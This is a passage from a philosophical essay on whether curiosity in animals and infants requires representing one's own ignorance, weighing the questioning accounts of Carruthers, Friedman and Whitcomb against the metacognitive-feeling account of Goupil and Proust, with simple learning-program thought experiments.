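Goupil and colleagues also considered whether infants might turn to a parent automatically when no location came to mind. If so, infants in the other group should have looked at their parents more on harder trials, but they did not. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not automatic, but the infants could have learned it in the training phase. A rule such as "with no location in mind, turn to your parent" would apply whether an infant had forgotten where the toy was or had never seen it, and following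 the rule would not require a thought about forgetting.

Older children give a further reason for caution. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) varied how much 3- and 4-year-olds knew about what was in a box. When the children had to decide whether to tell another person what was in it, they tended to take their own ignorance into account accurately. When the experimenters asked whether they knew, the same children tended to overstate their knowledge, perhaps because putting the answer into words was hard. Since the children who acted appropriately on their ignorance often failed to judge that they were ignorant, we can't infer the judgement from the action in a 20-month-old.

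### A program that declines and checks

The simple learner could pass the dot task. We can treat each perceived density as a state with three actions: sparse, dense and decline. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, −2 for a mistake and 0 for declining, then declining is better on average whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. With a small learning rate and enough trials, the values in the learner's table would come to reflect this, and it would decline boxes that seemed close to the boundary. The novelty bonus would make little difference, because the next box doesn't depend on the response. If its sensor were noisy, the learner would also be more accurate when it could decline than when it had to answer, for the same reason as the model of the rats.

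The learning agent could also pass a two-tube test if we gave it a memory that holds "food in A", "food in B" or nothing. Suppose that finding food is worth 1, and that looking first always reveals the food but the delay reduces its value to 0.9.

| What the memory holds | Value of choosing a tube now | Value of looking first |
|---|---|---|
| The food's location | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.9 |

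After some practice, the learner would look only when its memory was empty, because looking in that state had been rewarded. Nothing in the program represents the learner or what it knows.

A program that does not represent itself can pass these tests, so passing them doesn't show metacognition in an animal or a machine. Goupil and colleagues mention that bees have also put off choices or sought more information when their evidence was incomplete, and we should be equally careful about what we infer from that. Failing the tests doesn't rule out metacognition, because even a program with a detailed and accurate record of its own ignorance would never decline a question if the rewards made guessing worthwhile.

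If remembered pictures replaced the dots, the simple learner's table would have no learned values for them and it would have to start again, whereas the macaques could use what they had learned. Their success is better evidence of metacognition than the original opt-out results, but it isn't conclusive. A different program could estimate the odds that each answer is right in any task and compare the likely rewards. It could decline sensibly on its first trial with the new pictures, even though its estimates would be about the answers and not about itself.

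## Curiosity as an attitude towards a question

A monkey that looks into two tubes before choosing one may be guided by the question *where is the food?* Some philosophers think that all curiosity has a question as its content. On this questioning account, an animal with no concept of knowledge could be curious, as long as it could think about what its question was about.

### Three versions of the account

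Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, starts from an argument by Jonathan Kvanvig, who pointed out that small children and animals are curious although they lack the concepts of knowledge and truth. Kvanvig suggested that they want to *ascertain* whether something is so. Whitcomb replies that a toddler is no more likely to have the concept of ascertaining than the concept of knowing, so the argument also counts against Kvanvig's own suggestion.

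Whitcomb then considers a defence of the view that curiosity is a desire to know. A child who lacks the concept of knowledge might still want knowledge under some simpler concept, just as Aristotle, when thirsty, wanted H₂O under the concept *water* without having heard of hydrogen. Whitcomb thinks this fails too, because a child could be curious without having any concept of the state that would satisfy her. He still thinks curiosity is a desire, so he gives up the usual view that a desire's content must include a concept of what would satisfy it. A child without the concept of knowledge can still be curious about dogs, though not about knowledge itself.

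He also draws a parallel with speech. People express a belief by asserting its content. They express curiosity by asking a question, so that question should be the content of the curiosity. The parallel is suggestive, but people also express ordinary desires by asking questions. Someone who asks "Is there any salt?" at dinner usually wants the salt, and the content of that desire isn't a question.

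Friedman (2014), in *Question-Directed Attitudes*, argues that curiosity, wondering, inquiry, investigation and suspending judgement all have questions as their contents. English gives this some support. Alice can be curious about *whether* dogs wag their tails, but nobody would say "Alice is curious that dogs wag their tails". Friedman gives this evidence little weight, because Alice can also have beliefs about who robbed the bank, and nobody concludes that the content of a belief is a question. Her main argument is by elimination. She examines other contents that these attitudes might have and argues that none is adequate.

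In *Basic Questions*, Carruthers (2018) argues that questioning attitudes exist before language and are widespread among animals. On his view, they are a basic part of the mind rather than something children build out of beliefs and desires as they grow up.

These philosophers disagree about what kind of attitude curiosity is. Whitcomb calls it "a desire at questions for knowledge". Haziza reads Friedman and Carruthers as treating it as an attitude of its own kind, not a desire. Haziza finds Whitcomb's version implausible because one can desire the answer to a question but hardly the question itself. Friedman and Carruthers avoid that objection, but they have to explain why "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know why" sounds incoherent.

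Carruthers and Williams suggest that infants start with a few basic concepts for understanding minds, such as THINK, WANT and SEE, but not a concept of curiosity. People would therefore have to build that concept from others, perhaps as WANT TO THINK. If so, everyday talk would connect curiosity with wanting to know even if curiosity itself involved no thought of knowing. This would explain Haziza's examples, but it is a conjecture about how the concept develops, and everyday talk might still be right about curiosity.

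Philosophers disagree about what satisfies curiosity. Suppose Ann is curious who won the game and a friend tells her, wrongly, that the home team did. Carruthers holds that her curiosity is satisfied once she comes to believe an answer. Whitcomb compares someone in her position to a hungry person who takes a pill that makes him feel nourished, and says that only knowledge would satisfy her curiosity. Friedman says that knowledge, or something similar, relieves curiosity. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "satisfied", which can mean that a state has ended or that it has achieved its purpose. To explain when an animal stops searching, we need to know what ends its curiosity, and a false belief can do that.

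### Questions as sets of answers

A question, in this sense, is what an interrogative sentence expresses. Unlike a proposition, it has answers and is neither true nor false. Many linguists and philosophers identify a question with the set of its possible answers. Friedman's example, whether Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest, has two possible answers, that he did and that he did not. Someone might sensibly respond "Who is Tenzing Norgay?", but that isn't one of the answers.

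Other questions have more answers. If three people were invited to a party, the question of who came has eight possible complete answers, because each person either came or didn't. Exactly one of the eight is true. Learning that one of them, Alice, came is a partial answer, because it rules out four of the eight.

This also shows how two people's curiosity can overlap. In another of Friedman's examples, you are curious who ate the last slice of pizza and I am curious whether Alice ate it. If we learn that John ate it, we both have our answers. If we learn only that Alice didn't, I have my answer but you are still curious.

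On a rival view, a question is more like a proposition with a gap, such as *— ate the last slice*, and an answer fills the gap. Friedman leaves open which view is right. On either view, a creature with a question in mind must somehow leave something undecided.

### A monkey and two tubes

Suppose a monkey sees someone put food in tube A or tube B but can't see which. Carruthers and Williams would explain its next actions roughly as follows. The monkey wants the food but can't find the information it needs to get it. This failure triggers an attitude with the content *whether the food is in A or in B*. The attitude inclines the monkey to approach and look, much as fear inclines an animal to run, and it can also lead the monkey to plan. When the monkey sees the food in tube B, it comes to believe that the food is in B. That belief matches one of the possible answers, so the attitude stops driving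 its behaviour. The monkey is still hungry, so it reaches into B.

The content of the attitude explains why only some discoveries end the search. If the monkey notices that tube B is dirty, it has learned something about B but has not answered the question. If it sees that A is empty, it has its answer, although it would have to keep looking if there were a third tube.

A defender of the desire-to-know account would say that the monkey believes it doesn't know where the food is and wants to know. The monkey would look in the same places whether or not that is true. Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment with people that might distinguish the two explanations. Participants would search for information while also judging how confident they were, or while doing an equally hard task without such judgements. If searching depends on metacognition, the confidence judgements should disrupt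 it more than the other task does, but Carruthers and Williams predict that they won't.

The monkey in this example wants to know where the food is only so that it can eat. Haziza would not call that curiosity, for the same reason he excludes the person who needs to know whether the pharmacy is open. Carruthers and Williams also distinguish curiosity from this kind of search, but they think questioning attitudes drive both. So if monkeys search sensibly for food, this may show that they have questions in mind without showing that they are curious.

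### The concepts a question needs

According to *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, the account requires only simple concepts such as WHAT, WHERE, WHEN and WHO, and a few others for particular topics. A pigeon that is curious about when food will arrive needs WHEN and FOOD. If someone sets a high standard for having a concept, a representation that works like a concept would be enough.

Even this may be too much for some animals. Insects can represent particular places and intervals of time without having the general idea of *where* or *when*. The monkey with two tubes might not need the general idea either, since the question of *whether the food is in A or in B* involves only the food and two places. But an animal that looks for food with no particular places in mind seems to need something closer to the general idea of *where*.

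Carruthers and Williams attribute questioning attitudes at least to mammals and birds. They cite the neuroscientist Panksepp, who identified a motivational state he called SEEKING, mostly in rats and cats. People who receive electrical stimulation in parts of the brain thought to produce this state most often report intense interest and a sense that something very interesting is happening or about to happen. This is good evidence for a basic state of interest, but weaker evidence that its content is a question, because a person can feel that something interesting is about to happen without having any particular question in mind.

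Pigeons and capuchins also create a difficulty, because they have failed tests in which macaques looked for missing information before choosing. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins tend to try everything quickly, while macaques approach problems more cautiously. That may be so, but a questioning attitude explains less the more often animals that have it fail to look for the answer.

### What toddlers express when they ask

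In *Questions in Development* (2020), Carruthers argues that infants and toddlers express first-order questioning attitudes when they ask questions. A toddler who says "Where ball?" directly expresses an attitude with the content *where the ball is*, without first having to notice that she doesn't know where it is.

Adults express most of their beliefs in the same way. Someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief about the weather and need not be thinking about her beliefs. This helps explain how a child could ask good questions before she can reliably say what she knows, as with the 3- and 4-year-olds who overstated their knowledge when the experimenters asked about it.

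Infants also direct their requests at well-informed adults. Besides a question about the world, this may require some idea of what an adult has seen or can tell them, but an infant could have that idea without thinking about her own ignorance. Carruthers can allow this, since he and Williams hold that children begin to understand other people's minds in infancy.

### Does the question depend on noticing ignorance?

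Emotions usually begin with an appraisal. An animal is afraid of a bear because something in its mind has assessed the bear as dangerous. If curiosity also begins with an appraisal, the obvious candidate is the animal's assessment that it doesn't know something. The animal would then need metacognition before it could have a question, which would remove much of the reason for preferring the questioning account.

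Carruthers answered in 2018 that ignorance can cause a state without the creature representing its ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* uses standard models of recognition to explain how this might work. In these models, groups of neurons stand for different possibilities. Each group becomes more active as evidence for its possibility comes in, and suppresses the others. The brain settles on the possibility whose group first reaches a threshold.

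Suppose a female chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent. The neurons for *the dominant male will win* soon reach the threshold, so she expects him to win and stops paying attention. On another day, the second-ranking male threatens the dominant one. The neurons for the two possible outcomes inhibit each other, and neither group reaches the threshold. Because the result matters to her, this causes an attitude with the content *who will win*, and she looks up to watch. Her brain has represented both ways the fight could end without her thinking about what she knows.

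This answers the objection if the stalemate can produce the question by itself. But a brain contains many unfinished competitions, and something has to make this one lead to a question. If part of the brain has the function of detecting such stalemates, it is natural to say that its activity represents ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* itself describes the chimpanzee as "in effect" representing her ignorance implicitly. A defender of the questioning account can accept this as long as the chimpanzee doesn't represent it *as* ignorance, and Carruthers later proposed a separate ignorance signal of that kind, which would help cause the question without being part of its content.

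### Answers that arrive by degrees

A rat pup's urge to explore a new maze fades gradually. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that this is a problem for the questioning account because a simple question seems to be either answered or not. If someone asks "What is near here?" and hears that a church is a block away, she has an answer. Learning any small thing about the maze should then answer the rat pup's question and end its curiosity, but the pup keeps exploring.

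One reply is that what a speaker means by a question can be more specific than the words. If a visitor asks what is nearby just after she and a friend have agreed to have lunch, she wants to hear about restaurants, and telling her about a church doesn't help. Someone who asks the same thing while viewing a house she might buy could want to hear about the church, the playground and the bus stop, and each would be part of the answer. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* accepts this for people but doubts that a rat or a bee has such a specific question. The rat's question would have to be something like *what the main landmarks are around here, well enough to find one's way later*.

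The objection may make the rat's question more complicated than it needs to be. As Haziza points out, a complete answer to some questions must cover every case, while for others one or two cases are enough. If the rat's question is what lies down *each* corridor, a single discovery answers only part of it. With four corridors, each of which either has a way out or doesn't, there are sixteen possible complete answers, and exploring the corridors one by one reduces these to eight, four, two and finally one. On this reading, curiosity could fade as fewer possibilities remain, without any extra idea of landmarks that are good enough for navigation.

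An infant's fading curiosity about a new toy is harder to explain, because it isn't clear that she is ruling out separate answers. A defender of the account could say that the question stays the same while the attitude weakens, just as a person halfway through a meal still wants to eat, but less. This is reasonable, but if familiarity with the toy weakens the attitude, then familiarity explains why her curiosity fades, and the question adds little.

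### Weighing a question against a bear

The most serious objection concerns how we weigh curiosity against other motives when making decisions. When an animal appraises a cake as delicious, the cake comes to seem good, and when it appraises a bear as dangerous, the bear's approach comes to seem bad. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* calls this goodness or badness "valence". Many researchers think that the brain uses valence as a common currency for comparing different things. Even bees will tolerate more heat for a stronger sugar solution. But it is unclear what it would mean for the question *what will the bear do?* to seem good or bad. If the question has no valence, it is also unclear how someone weighs her curiosity about the bear against her fear of it.

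Animals seem to weigh information against other things they want, since monkeys give up water to get it. Carruthers and Williams themselves say that curiosity and hunger can compete and that animals trade one off against the other.

A defender can answer that the valence belongs to the state of curiosity rather than to its content. Curiosity is unpleasant when frustrated and rewarding when satisfied. But the person facing the bear has to decide before she finds anything out. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* argues that she would have to anticipate how rewarding getting an answer, and so learning something, would be, which would bring metacognition back into the account.

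That conclusion doesn't follow. The attitude could have a strength, and a strong urge to watch could outweigh a weaker urge to run without her imagining what it would be like to learn. This reply fits Whitcomb's version most easily, because desires differ in strength whatever their contents. But curiosity and fear would still need a common scale of strength, and the account includes nothing that determines a question's place on it. It would also have to explain why monkeys give up more for some pieces of information than for others. A defender could let the strength depend on how uncertain the animal is and how much the outcome matters to it, but this would be an addition to the idea that curiosity has a question as its content.

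### Whether the simple learner has a question

The simple learner isn't curious on any of these versions, because nothing in it has a question as its content. Its table compares two actions, one for each door, rather than two possible answers to a question.

For the table to contain the question of which door is worth more, the learner would have to leave both possible answers open, that A is and that B is. But once it has tried A, its table ranks A higher even if it has never tried B. On the first trial the values are equal, which looks more like an open question, but the learner picks a door at random, and the tie gives it no reason to find out which door deserves the higher value. The counter doesn't contain a question either, because a number of visits leaves nothing about the room undecided.

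The learner wouldn't have to consider possible answers to a question to be curious about it. *Wondering on and with Purpose* (2022) proposes that *wondering* about a question means considering various possible answers as possible answers, and distinguishes this from curiosity. A monkey could perhaps be curious where the food is without wondering in this sense. But something must make the monkey's state about *where the food is*. For instance, finding out where the food is would end the search, and other discoveries would not. The learner has no state that depends on a particular answer in this way.

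The learner's first visit to room B is the closest it comes to reaching an answer, but it stores nothing about what is in the room, so it forms no belief that could match a question. Its behaviour also changes in the wrong direction. The monkey stops looking once it has seen the food, whereas the learner starts going back to room B after its first visit.

High starting values would bring the learner a little closer to Carruthers's account, because its ignorance would then cause it to explore even though it doesn't represent that ignorance, which his 2018 reply allows. But on his account ignorance causes a question, which leads to the search. The learner would go straight from having no experience of the door to going through it, without forming a question.

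The learner can still weigh novelty against food because both contribute to the same reward value. An agent can therefore trade exploration against other rewards without having any question in mind.

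## Sensing ignorance without a concept of knowledge

An animal's curiosity has to start at about the right time and stop once the animal has learned enough. A question alone can't explain this, because *where is the food?* doesn't include how much the animal already knows. Several writers think that something in the animal tracks its ignorance, even though the animal has no concept of knowledge. Joëlle Proust and Louise Goupil think it is a feeling that comes from monitoring how one's thinking is going. Carruthers, who used to deny that curious animals need to represent their ignorance, now thinks that their brains contain a signal with the content *not known*.

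### Feelings about how thinking is going

When you can't immediately recall a name, you may feel within a second or so that it will come. Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, follows the psychologist Asher Koriat in thinking that this feeling depends on how the search is running. The cues include how soon something comes to mind, how long the search lasts and how many alternatives it brings up. A quick search provides the same kind of cue whether the name is an actor's or a river's. The feeling probably doesn't come from finding the name in memory, since you could then say it.

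This is why Proust thinks that a creature can monitor its thinking without having concepts of mental states. Someone who thinks *I know that this river is the Loire* is thinking about a piece of knowledge and what it is knowledge of. A feeling that depends on the speed of a search need not refer to either. Proust still calls the monitoring metacognition, because she defines metacognition as a set of abilities for monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive activity. Cognitive activity is activity with an informational goal, such as remembering where something is. Some developmental psychologists use the term similarly. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* applies "procedural" metacognition to two-year-olds and other primates that keep track of missing information and look for it.

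In Proust's account, the processes that pick up these cues are unconscious, but they produce a conscious feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant. The creature is inclined to continue a search that feels easy, and to give up or look for help when it feels hard. The feeling doesn't force a decision. A person may be confident that a name will come to her and still stop trying because she has a train to catch.

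A 2013 experiment by Paulus, Proust and Sodian suggests that children can be sensitive to their own accuracy without being able to report it. Children aged three and a half learned which object went with which animal, and later tried to pick the right object out of four. They then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. We can't tell from their eye movements whether they felt how well they had done.

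### Learning what the feelings are worth

A slow search is a bad sign in some tasks and harmless in others, so a creature must learn how much weight to give each cue. Proust thinks it does so by *internal reinforcement*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the error is the difference between the reward a creature gets and the reward it expected. In internal reinforcement, the brain compares its present confidence with an average of its past confidence and past outcomes. Cues that have accompanied success come to produce more confidence.

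Whether a creature should act depends on what it could gain or lose as well as on its confidence. Suppose a rat is 70% confident that it knows which of two boxes holds food, and the food is worth 1. If a wrong choice loses 1, choosing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and the rat should choose. If a wrong choice loses 3, choosing with the same confidence is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the rat should choose neither box. Proust thinks that ordinary rewards help determine what the creature does with its confidence, while internal feedback determines how well that confidence matches its real chances of being right.

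She gives a lot of weight to a study by Adam Kepecs and colleagues that measured rats' confidence. A rat smelled a mixture of two odours, indicated which was stronger and then waited several seconds for its reward. It could give up and start a new trial, so the time it waited showed how confident it was. Even with the same mixture, rats were more confident when they chose correctly than when they chose wrongly. The activity of about 20% of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted whether the choice had been correct, and it was related to accuracy, not to the expected reward.

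A learned link between a mixture and a reward can't explain this, because the mixture was the same on both kinds of trial. But the rat could have waited longer on trials when the mixture smelled clearer to it, much as the economic model passed the opt-out test without monitoring itself. Proust can answer that responding to the strength of one's evidence is what she means by monitoring.

Goupil and Kouider tried to separate confidence from memory in infants aged 12 and 18 months. Each infant watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes and, after a delay, pointed to a box and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a pocket inside the box, so the researchers could measure how long the infant kept searching. Proust argues that if infants searched for longer only because they had a stronger memory, their persistence should depend only on the delay, but it also depended on whether they had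 pointed to the right box. *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants* concludes that infants can judge the accuracy of their own decisions. However, memories don't all fade at the same rate, so after the same delay, an infant who still remembered the location well would be more likely both to point correctly and to keep searching, even if she didn't assess her decision.

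### Curiosity as one of these feelings

Goupil and Proust (2023), in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling*, add curiosity to the feelings that procedural metacognition produces. Goupil (2025), summarising the paper for a seminar, says two kinds of monitoring together trigger curiosity. The creature evaluates its own need for information, and it predicts how likely it is to learn something significant by exploring its surroundings.

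The second step helps explain why we are so often indifferent to what we don't know. Suppose a covered dish and a page in a script you can't read are on the same table. You don't know what is in the dish or what is written on the page, but you can lift the lid and see what is in the dish, while staring at the page will teach you almost nothing. If curiosity depended only on noticing one's ignorance, the page should be at least as attractive as the dish. You could still be curious about the page, particularly if someone nearby could translate it.

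Goupil and Proust argue that the evidence and the computational models of curiosity fit their metacognitive account but are hard to explain if curiosity is a basic attitude of questioning. Proust had already argued that Carruthers's version of the questioning account was incomplete. If a gap in the animal's information triggers its curiosity, she thought, the account should explain whether anything assesses the gap, and by what standard. An animal might register only that it knows or doesn't know, or it might compare its level of uncertainty with a threshold. The account should also explain whether curiosity is an unpleasant state that learning relieves or a pleasant one that leads the animal to keep exploring.

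Suppose food is hidden in one of two tubes and a monkey can look before choosing. Looking is much more useful if the food is equally likely to be in either tube than if the monkey is 90% sure it is in tube A. The question *where is the food?* is the same in both cases, so something else has to explain why the monkey would look in the first case but not the second. A monitored level of uncertainty would explain it, and would also help explain why Wang and Hayden's macaques gave up more fluid to see the outcome of a more uncertain gamble.

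This shows that the questioning account is incomplete, but curiosity could still have a question as its content. A monitored need for information could produce a question, which would then direct the search. Proust wrote in 2019 that basic questioning might turn out to be very close to procedural metacognition, once someone had worked out how it is triggered and monitored. She thinks her own account still covers more, because the same feelings also explain how creatures judge their memories and perceptions.

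### Is every control system metacognitive?

Carruthers objected in 2017 that monitoring and control of this kind are found almost everywhere in cognition. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts how the movement should feel and corrects your arm if the prediction is wrong. It also tracks how reliable your senses are. Suppose you see a bell straight ahead but hear it 10 degrees to the right, and the variance of the error is 1 for sight and 4 for hearing. The best estimate weights each sense by the inverse of its variance, which is 80% for sight and 20% for hearing after scaling, so the bell seems to be 2 degrees to the right. The brain must respond to the quality of its own information to do this, but hardly anyone would call it metacognition. If Proust's definition covers it, calling curiosity metacognitive adds very little.

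Proust replies that her definition is narrower than this. It covers only control by the whole creature, not by some part of its brain, and only activities with an informational goal. A child at the edge of a stream usually wonders whether she can jump it, not whether she knows enough to jump it, so the processes that control her jump are not metacognitive. Proust makes an exception for dancers and actors, who need to assess the accuracy of their own movements. She also thinks that a creature is unaware of its automatic monitoring, whereas metacognition produces feelings that it can act on or disregard.

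The restriction to informational goals excludes the case of the cup, since the aim of reaching is to get hold of something. It doesn't obviously exclude the case of the bell, because combining sight and hearing is meant to give better information. To exclude it, Proust has to rely on the claim that the weighting of the two senses happens automatically, below the level of the whole creature, and without conscious feelings. So her answer is convincing for animals only if there is good reason to think that they have such feelings.

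Proust gives several reasons. Animals do about as well as people in some of these tasks, and use corresponding parts of the brain. They also combine their confidence with the expected reward. In a 2015 study by Beran and others, chimpanzees answered questions on a computer, and a dispenser some distance away delivered food for correct answers, which they lost if they didn't get there in time. The chimpanzees set off early more readily when they were more likely to have been right. Proust argues that a creature needs conscious feelings to compare things as different as confidence and food.

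The last argument is weak because a common scale can be useful for comparing confidence with food without being conscious. The simple learner adds a novelty bonus to an outside reward and gets a single number, and few people would infer that it feels anything. The similarities between human and animal brains are better evidence, although they apply more clearly to monkeys and rats than to insects. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* says that metacognitive feelings are probably less widespread among animals than curiosity is. It grants that animals have signals of their own need for information, but suggests that the feelings may matter mainly for explaining how people report being curious.

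### A race that ignorance can win

In 2018, Carruthers held that curiosity makes animals do things that tend to produce knowledge, without anything in them representing knowledge. He later changed this account because it had trouble explaining how animals get better at investigating. A hungry animal learns where to look for food because eating is pleasant when it is hungry. Similarly, an animal can learn good ways to investigate only if finding something out is rewarding. When a rat ignores food to explore its bedding, the food can't provide this reward, so something in the rat's brain must respond to the fact that it is learning.

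*The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* therefore adds two signals, with the contents *not known* and *learning is happening*. These signals are presumably what Carruthers thinks the metacognitive view gets right. Other writers cite the paper under several dates because the journal accepted it in 2021 and printed it in 2024 (Carruthers, *Articles on animals*).

The first signal comes from the race between groups of neurons, called *accumulators*, that explained the chimpanzee's interest in a fight. Carruthers proposes that ignorance has its own accumulator, which gathers activity when recognition is going badly and competes with the rest. He proposes this because, in his earlier explanation, curiosity began only when no accumulator reached the threshold. The brain would have had to wait for a time limit to pass to detect that failure, but curiosity often starts almost immediately.

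To illustrate the advantage with invented numbers, suppose each accumulator needs 30 units of evidence to win and 10 units arrive at each step. Evidence that doesn't support a familiar category goes to the accumulator for *not known*.

| What the cat sees | MOUSE, per step | BALL, per step | NOT KNOWN, per step | First to reach 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real mouse | 8 | 1 | 1 | MOUSE, at step 4 |
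| A mechanical toy | 3 | 2 | 5 | NOT KNOWN, at step 6 |

Without the third accumulator, and ignoring how accumulators suppress each other, the cat would take the toy for a mouse at step 10. A time limit of eight steps would prevent this mistake, but the cat would start investigating later and would miss any real mouse it saw too poorly to recognise in that time.

The best evidence for a separate accumulator comes from reading experiments in which people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether it is a word. They can reject a string such as "brulf" without searching their whole vocabulary. In 2012, Dufau and colleagues successfully modelled people's responses with a separate accumulator for "not a word", which grows when recognition fails. Deciding that a string is not a word is a lot like deciding that one doesn't recognise an object. But the people in these experiments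 were told to look for non-words and had a button to press when they saw one, so the model's success doesn't show that a cat's brain has a similar accumulator running whenever the cat looks at something.

In Carruthers's account, which Nagel quotes, the noise of the mechanical toy gets the cat's attention, but the cat doesn't recognise the toy. The accumulator for MOUSE partly activates stalking, pouncing and biting, the one for BALL activates patting and chasing, and the one for PAPER-ON-STRING activates chasing and biting. A fourth, for NOT KNOWN, activates attention, a cautious approach and some patting. If this one wins over the others, the cat investigates. As the toy becomes familiar, the NOT KNOWN signal weakens, and the cat enjoys what it learns.

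### Why the signal counts as representing ignorance

To represent ignorance, the signal must do more than correlate with it. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke in an empty forest doesn't represent fire to anyone. Carruthers adds that the information a signal carries must explain why it goes on producing the behaviour it does. When the NOT KNOWN accumulator wins, the cat looks more closely and sniffs, which is useful because the cat doesn't know what the toy is. If the signal appeared at random, the cat would waste time inspecting familiar mice, and evolution or learning would probably have removed the connection between the signal and investigation. Carruthers concludes that the signal represents the information it carries.

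The signal is about the cat as well as the toy, because it depends on whether this cat recognises the toy and not just on a property of the toy, such as being new or strange. A toy that a hundred other cats have played with will produce the signal in a cat that has never seen one like it, but a newly made toy won't if it is just like the one at home. A familiar mouse in thick fog might also produce the signal, although nothing about the mouse is new. The signal's content is therefore more accurately described as *not known* than as *new*, although a cat can't make this distinction itself.

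Carruthers thinks that the signal both indicates something and directs the cat to act, which explains how so simple a signal could be useful. A bird's alarm call can alert other birds to a nearby hawk and also make them hide, without having a separate part for each. In the same way, the NOT KNOWN signal registers the cat's failure to recognise the toy and makes the cat investigate.

In 2022, Carruthers and Williams looked for cases of model-free metacognition in animals. They rejected two possible cases and accepted two others. One was the ignorance signal, which they thought was involved in curiosity, interest and failed memory searches. The other was a signal of how much mental effort the animal is making, which helps it decide whether the effort is worthwhile. As in 2019, they denied that the standard experiments show that animals have even a simple model of their own minds.

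### Curiosity before anything is puzzling

Nagel's main objection is that Carruthers's account makes curiosity too reactive, since the cat has to encounter the toy before it can fail to recognise it. But some animals seem to go looking for things they don't understand. Rats cross a floor that gives them electric shocks to reach a new area, even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. A rat that digs through fresh bedding, with food in plain view, may not have come across anything there that it failed to predict.

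Carruthers could reply that the rats had already received a signal. Fresh bedding smells different from old bedding, and a rat at the edge of the electric floor may see or smell an unfamiliar place on the other side. He could also use his claim that learning is rewarding. If a rat has often enjoyed exploring new places, the prospect of another one could attract it before anything there has puzzled it. This second reply is plausible, but it changes the account, because an expectation of learning would move the rat and the ignorance signal would come later. Goupil and Proust can explain the rats' behavior more easily, because their second monitoring step is a prediction about how much there is to learn nearby.

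Nagel also imagines someone who has promised not to open an envelope. It sits on the hall table for three days and looks the same throughout, but she becomes more and more curious about what is in it. She recognises the envelope, so if curiosity depends on a failure of recognition, it isn't clear why she is curious at all, let alone why her curiosity grows.

Her curiosity is fairly easy to explain. Accumulators can compete over possible outcomes as well as kinds of object, as they did when the chimpanzee couldn't predict the fight. Each time she walks past, she may imagine a cheque or a letter from a lawyer, and none of these possibilities wins. The signal then registers her ignorance of the contents. But she knows no less about the contents on the third day than on the first, so her ignorance can't explain the increase in her curiosity. Something else has to grow, perhaps the number of exciting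 possibilities she has thought of or the unpleasantness of resisting the urge to look. Goupil and Proust face much the same difficulty, since the chance of learning something by opening the envelope hasn't changed either. They could say that her need for the information has increased, but they would have to explain why.

Carruthers thinks ignorance makes a person curious only if it also seems relevant to her present goals or to her longer-standing interests and values. In his example, a visitor to a park notices something moving in a tree. If she likes wildlife, she goes closer to see what it is; otherwise, she may keep walking.

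Nagel doubts that interests can play this role in general, and her best example is an experiment by Hsee and Ruan with trick pens. People waiting alone for four minutes could click the pens if they liked. Pens with a red sticker always gave a mild shock, those with a green sticker never did, and those with a yellow sticker might or might not. On average, people clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. They are unlikely to have had a standing interest in pens or shocks. Similarly, octopuses tow plastic toys across the water for no obvious purpose. If Carruthers replied that everyone has some interest in avoiding shocks or in knowing what things do, interests would be so broad that almost anything would be relevant, and the requirement would no longer help predict what people will be curious about. Nagel suggests that the yellow pens attract people because they can easily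 learn something by clicking them.

Nagel's last objection is about how curiosity benefits the animal. Carruthers sometimes writes that the function of curiosity is to produce knowledge, and at other times that it is to produce a belief that answers the question. Suppose the cat wrongly decides that the toy is a mouse. The competition between the accumulators is over and the cat can act without hesitating, but it would have been better off still confused. Nagel argues that if curiosity only made animals decisive, it would be hard to see why it is useful. She allows that Carruthers can answer this, since natural selection will have favoured ways of investigating that usually lead to the truth. But then the benefit of curiosity depends on its tendency to produce knowledge, even though a false belief is enough to end it.

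### What the two accounts still disagree about

Once Carruthers accepts an ignorance signal, he and Proust agree about a great deal. Both think a rat can register its own ignorance and respond sensibly without having the concept of ignorance. Carruthers has even started to call this "metacognition", and whether to use that word was a large part of their earlier argument.

Goupil and Proust still disagree with Carruthers about whether curiosity requires a feeling. For Goupil and Proust, curiosity is a feeling, which the creature experiences and may or may not act on. For Carruthers, it is a motivating attitude towards a question, caused by a signal in the brain that the creature need not be aware of. An insect with an unconscious ignorance signal and a simple question about where its hive is could therefore be curious on Carruthers's account, but on Goupil and Proust's it would also need the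 feeling.

The accounts also differ on what the creature keeps track of. In Proust's account, the creature monitors how well its thinking is going, and it gets better at this by comparing its confidence with its results. Carruthers's signal could be much cruder, because an accumulator can register a failure of recognition without any record of how often the animal has been right. Goupil and Proust also include a prediction of how much there is to learn, whereas Carruthers's second signal responds to learning as it occurs. Both accounts could explain why a cat would eventually lose interest in something it could never make sense of, such as a toy that moved completely at random. Carruthers would say that investigating the toy stopped being rewarding, while Goupil and Proust would say that the cat came to expect to learn nothing.

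These explanations could predict different behavior when the cat next meets a toy of this kind. If the cat predicts how much it will learn, it should be less curious from the start, whereas if its curiosity depends only on an ignorance signal, it should begin as curious as it was about the first toy and give up later. But Carruthers also accepts that animals can learn what is rewarding to investigate, so a cat that ignored the second toy would not refute his account.

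### Whether the learner's visit count represents ignorance

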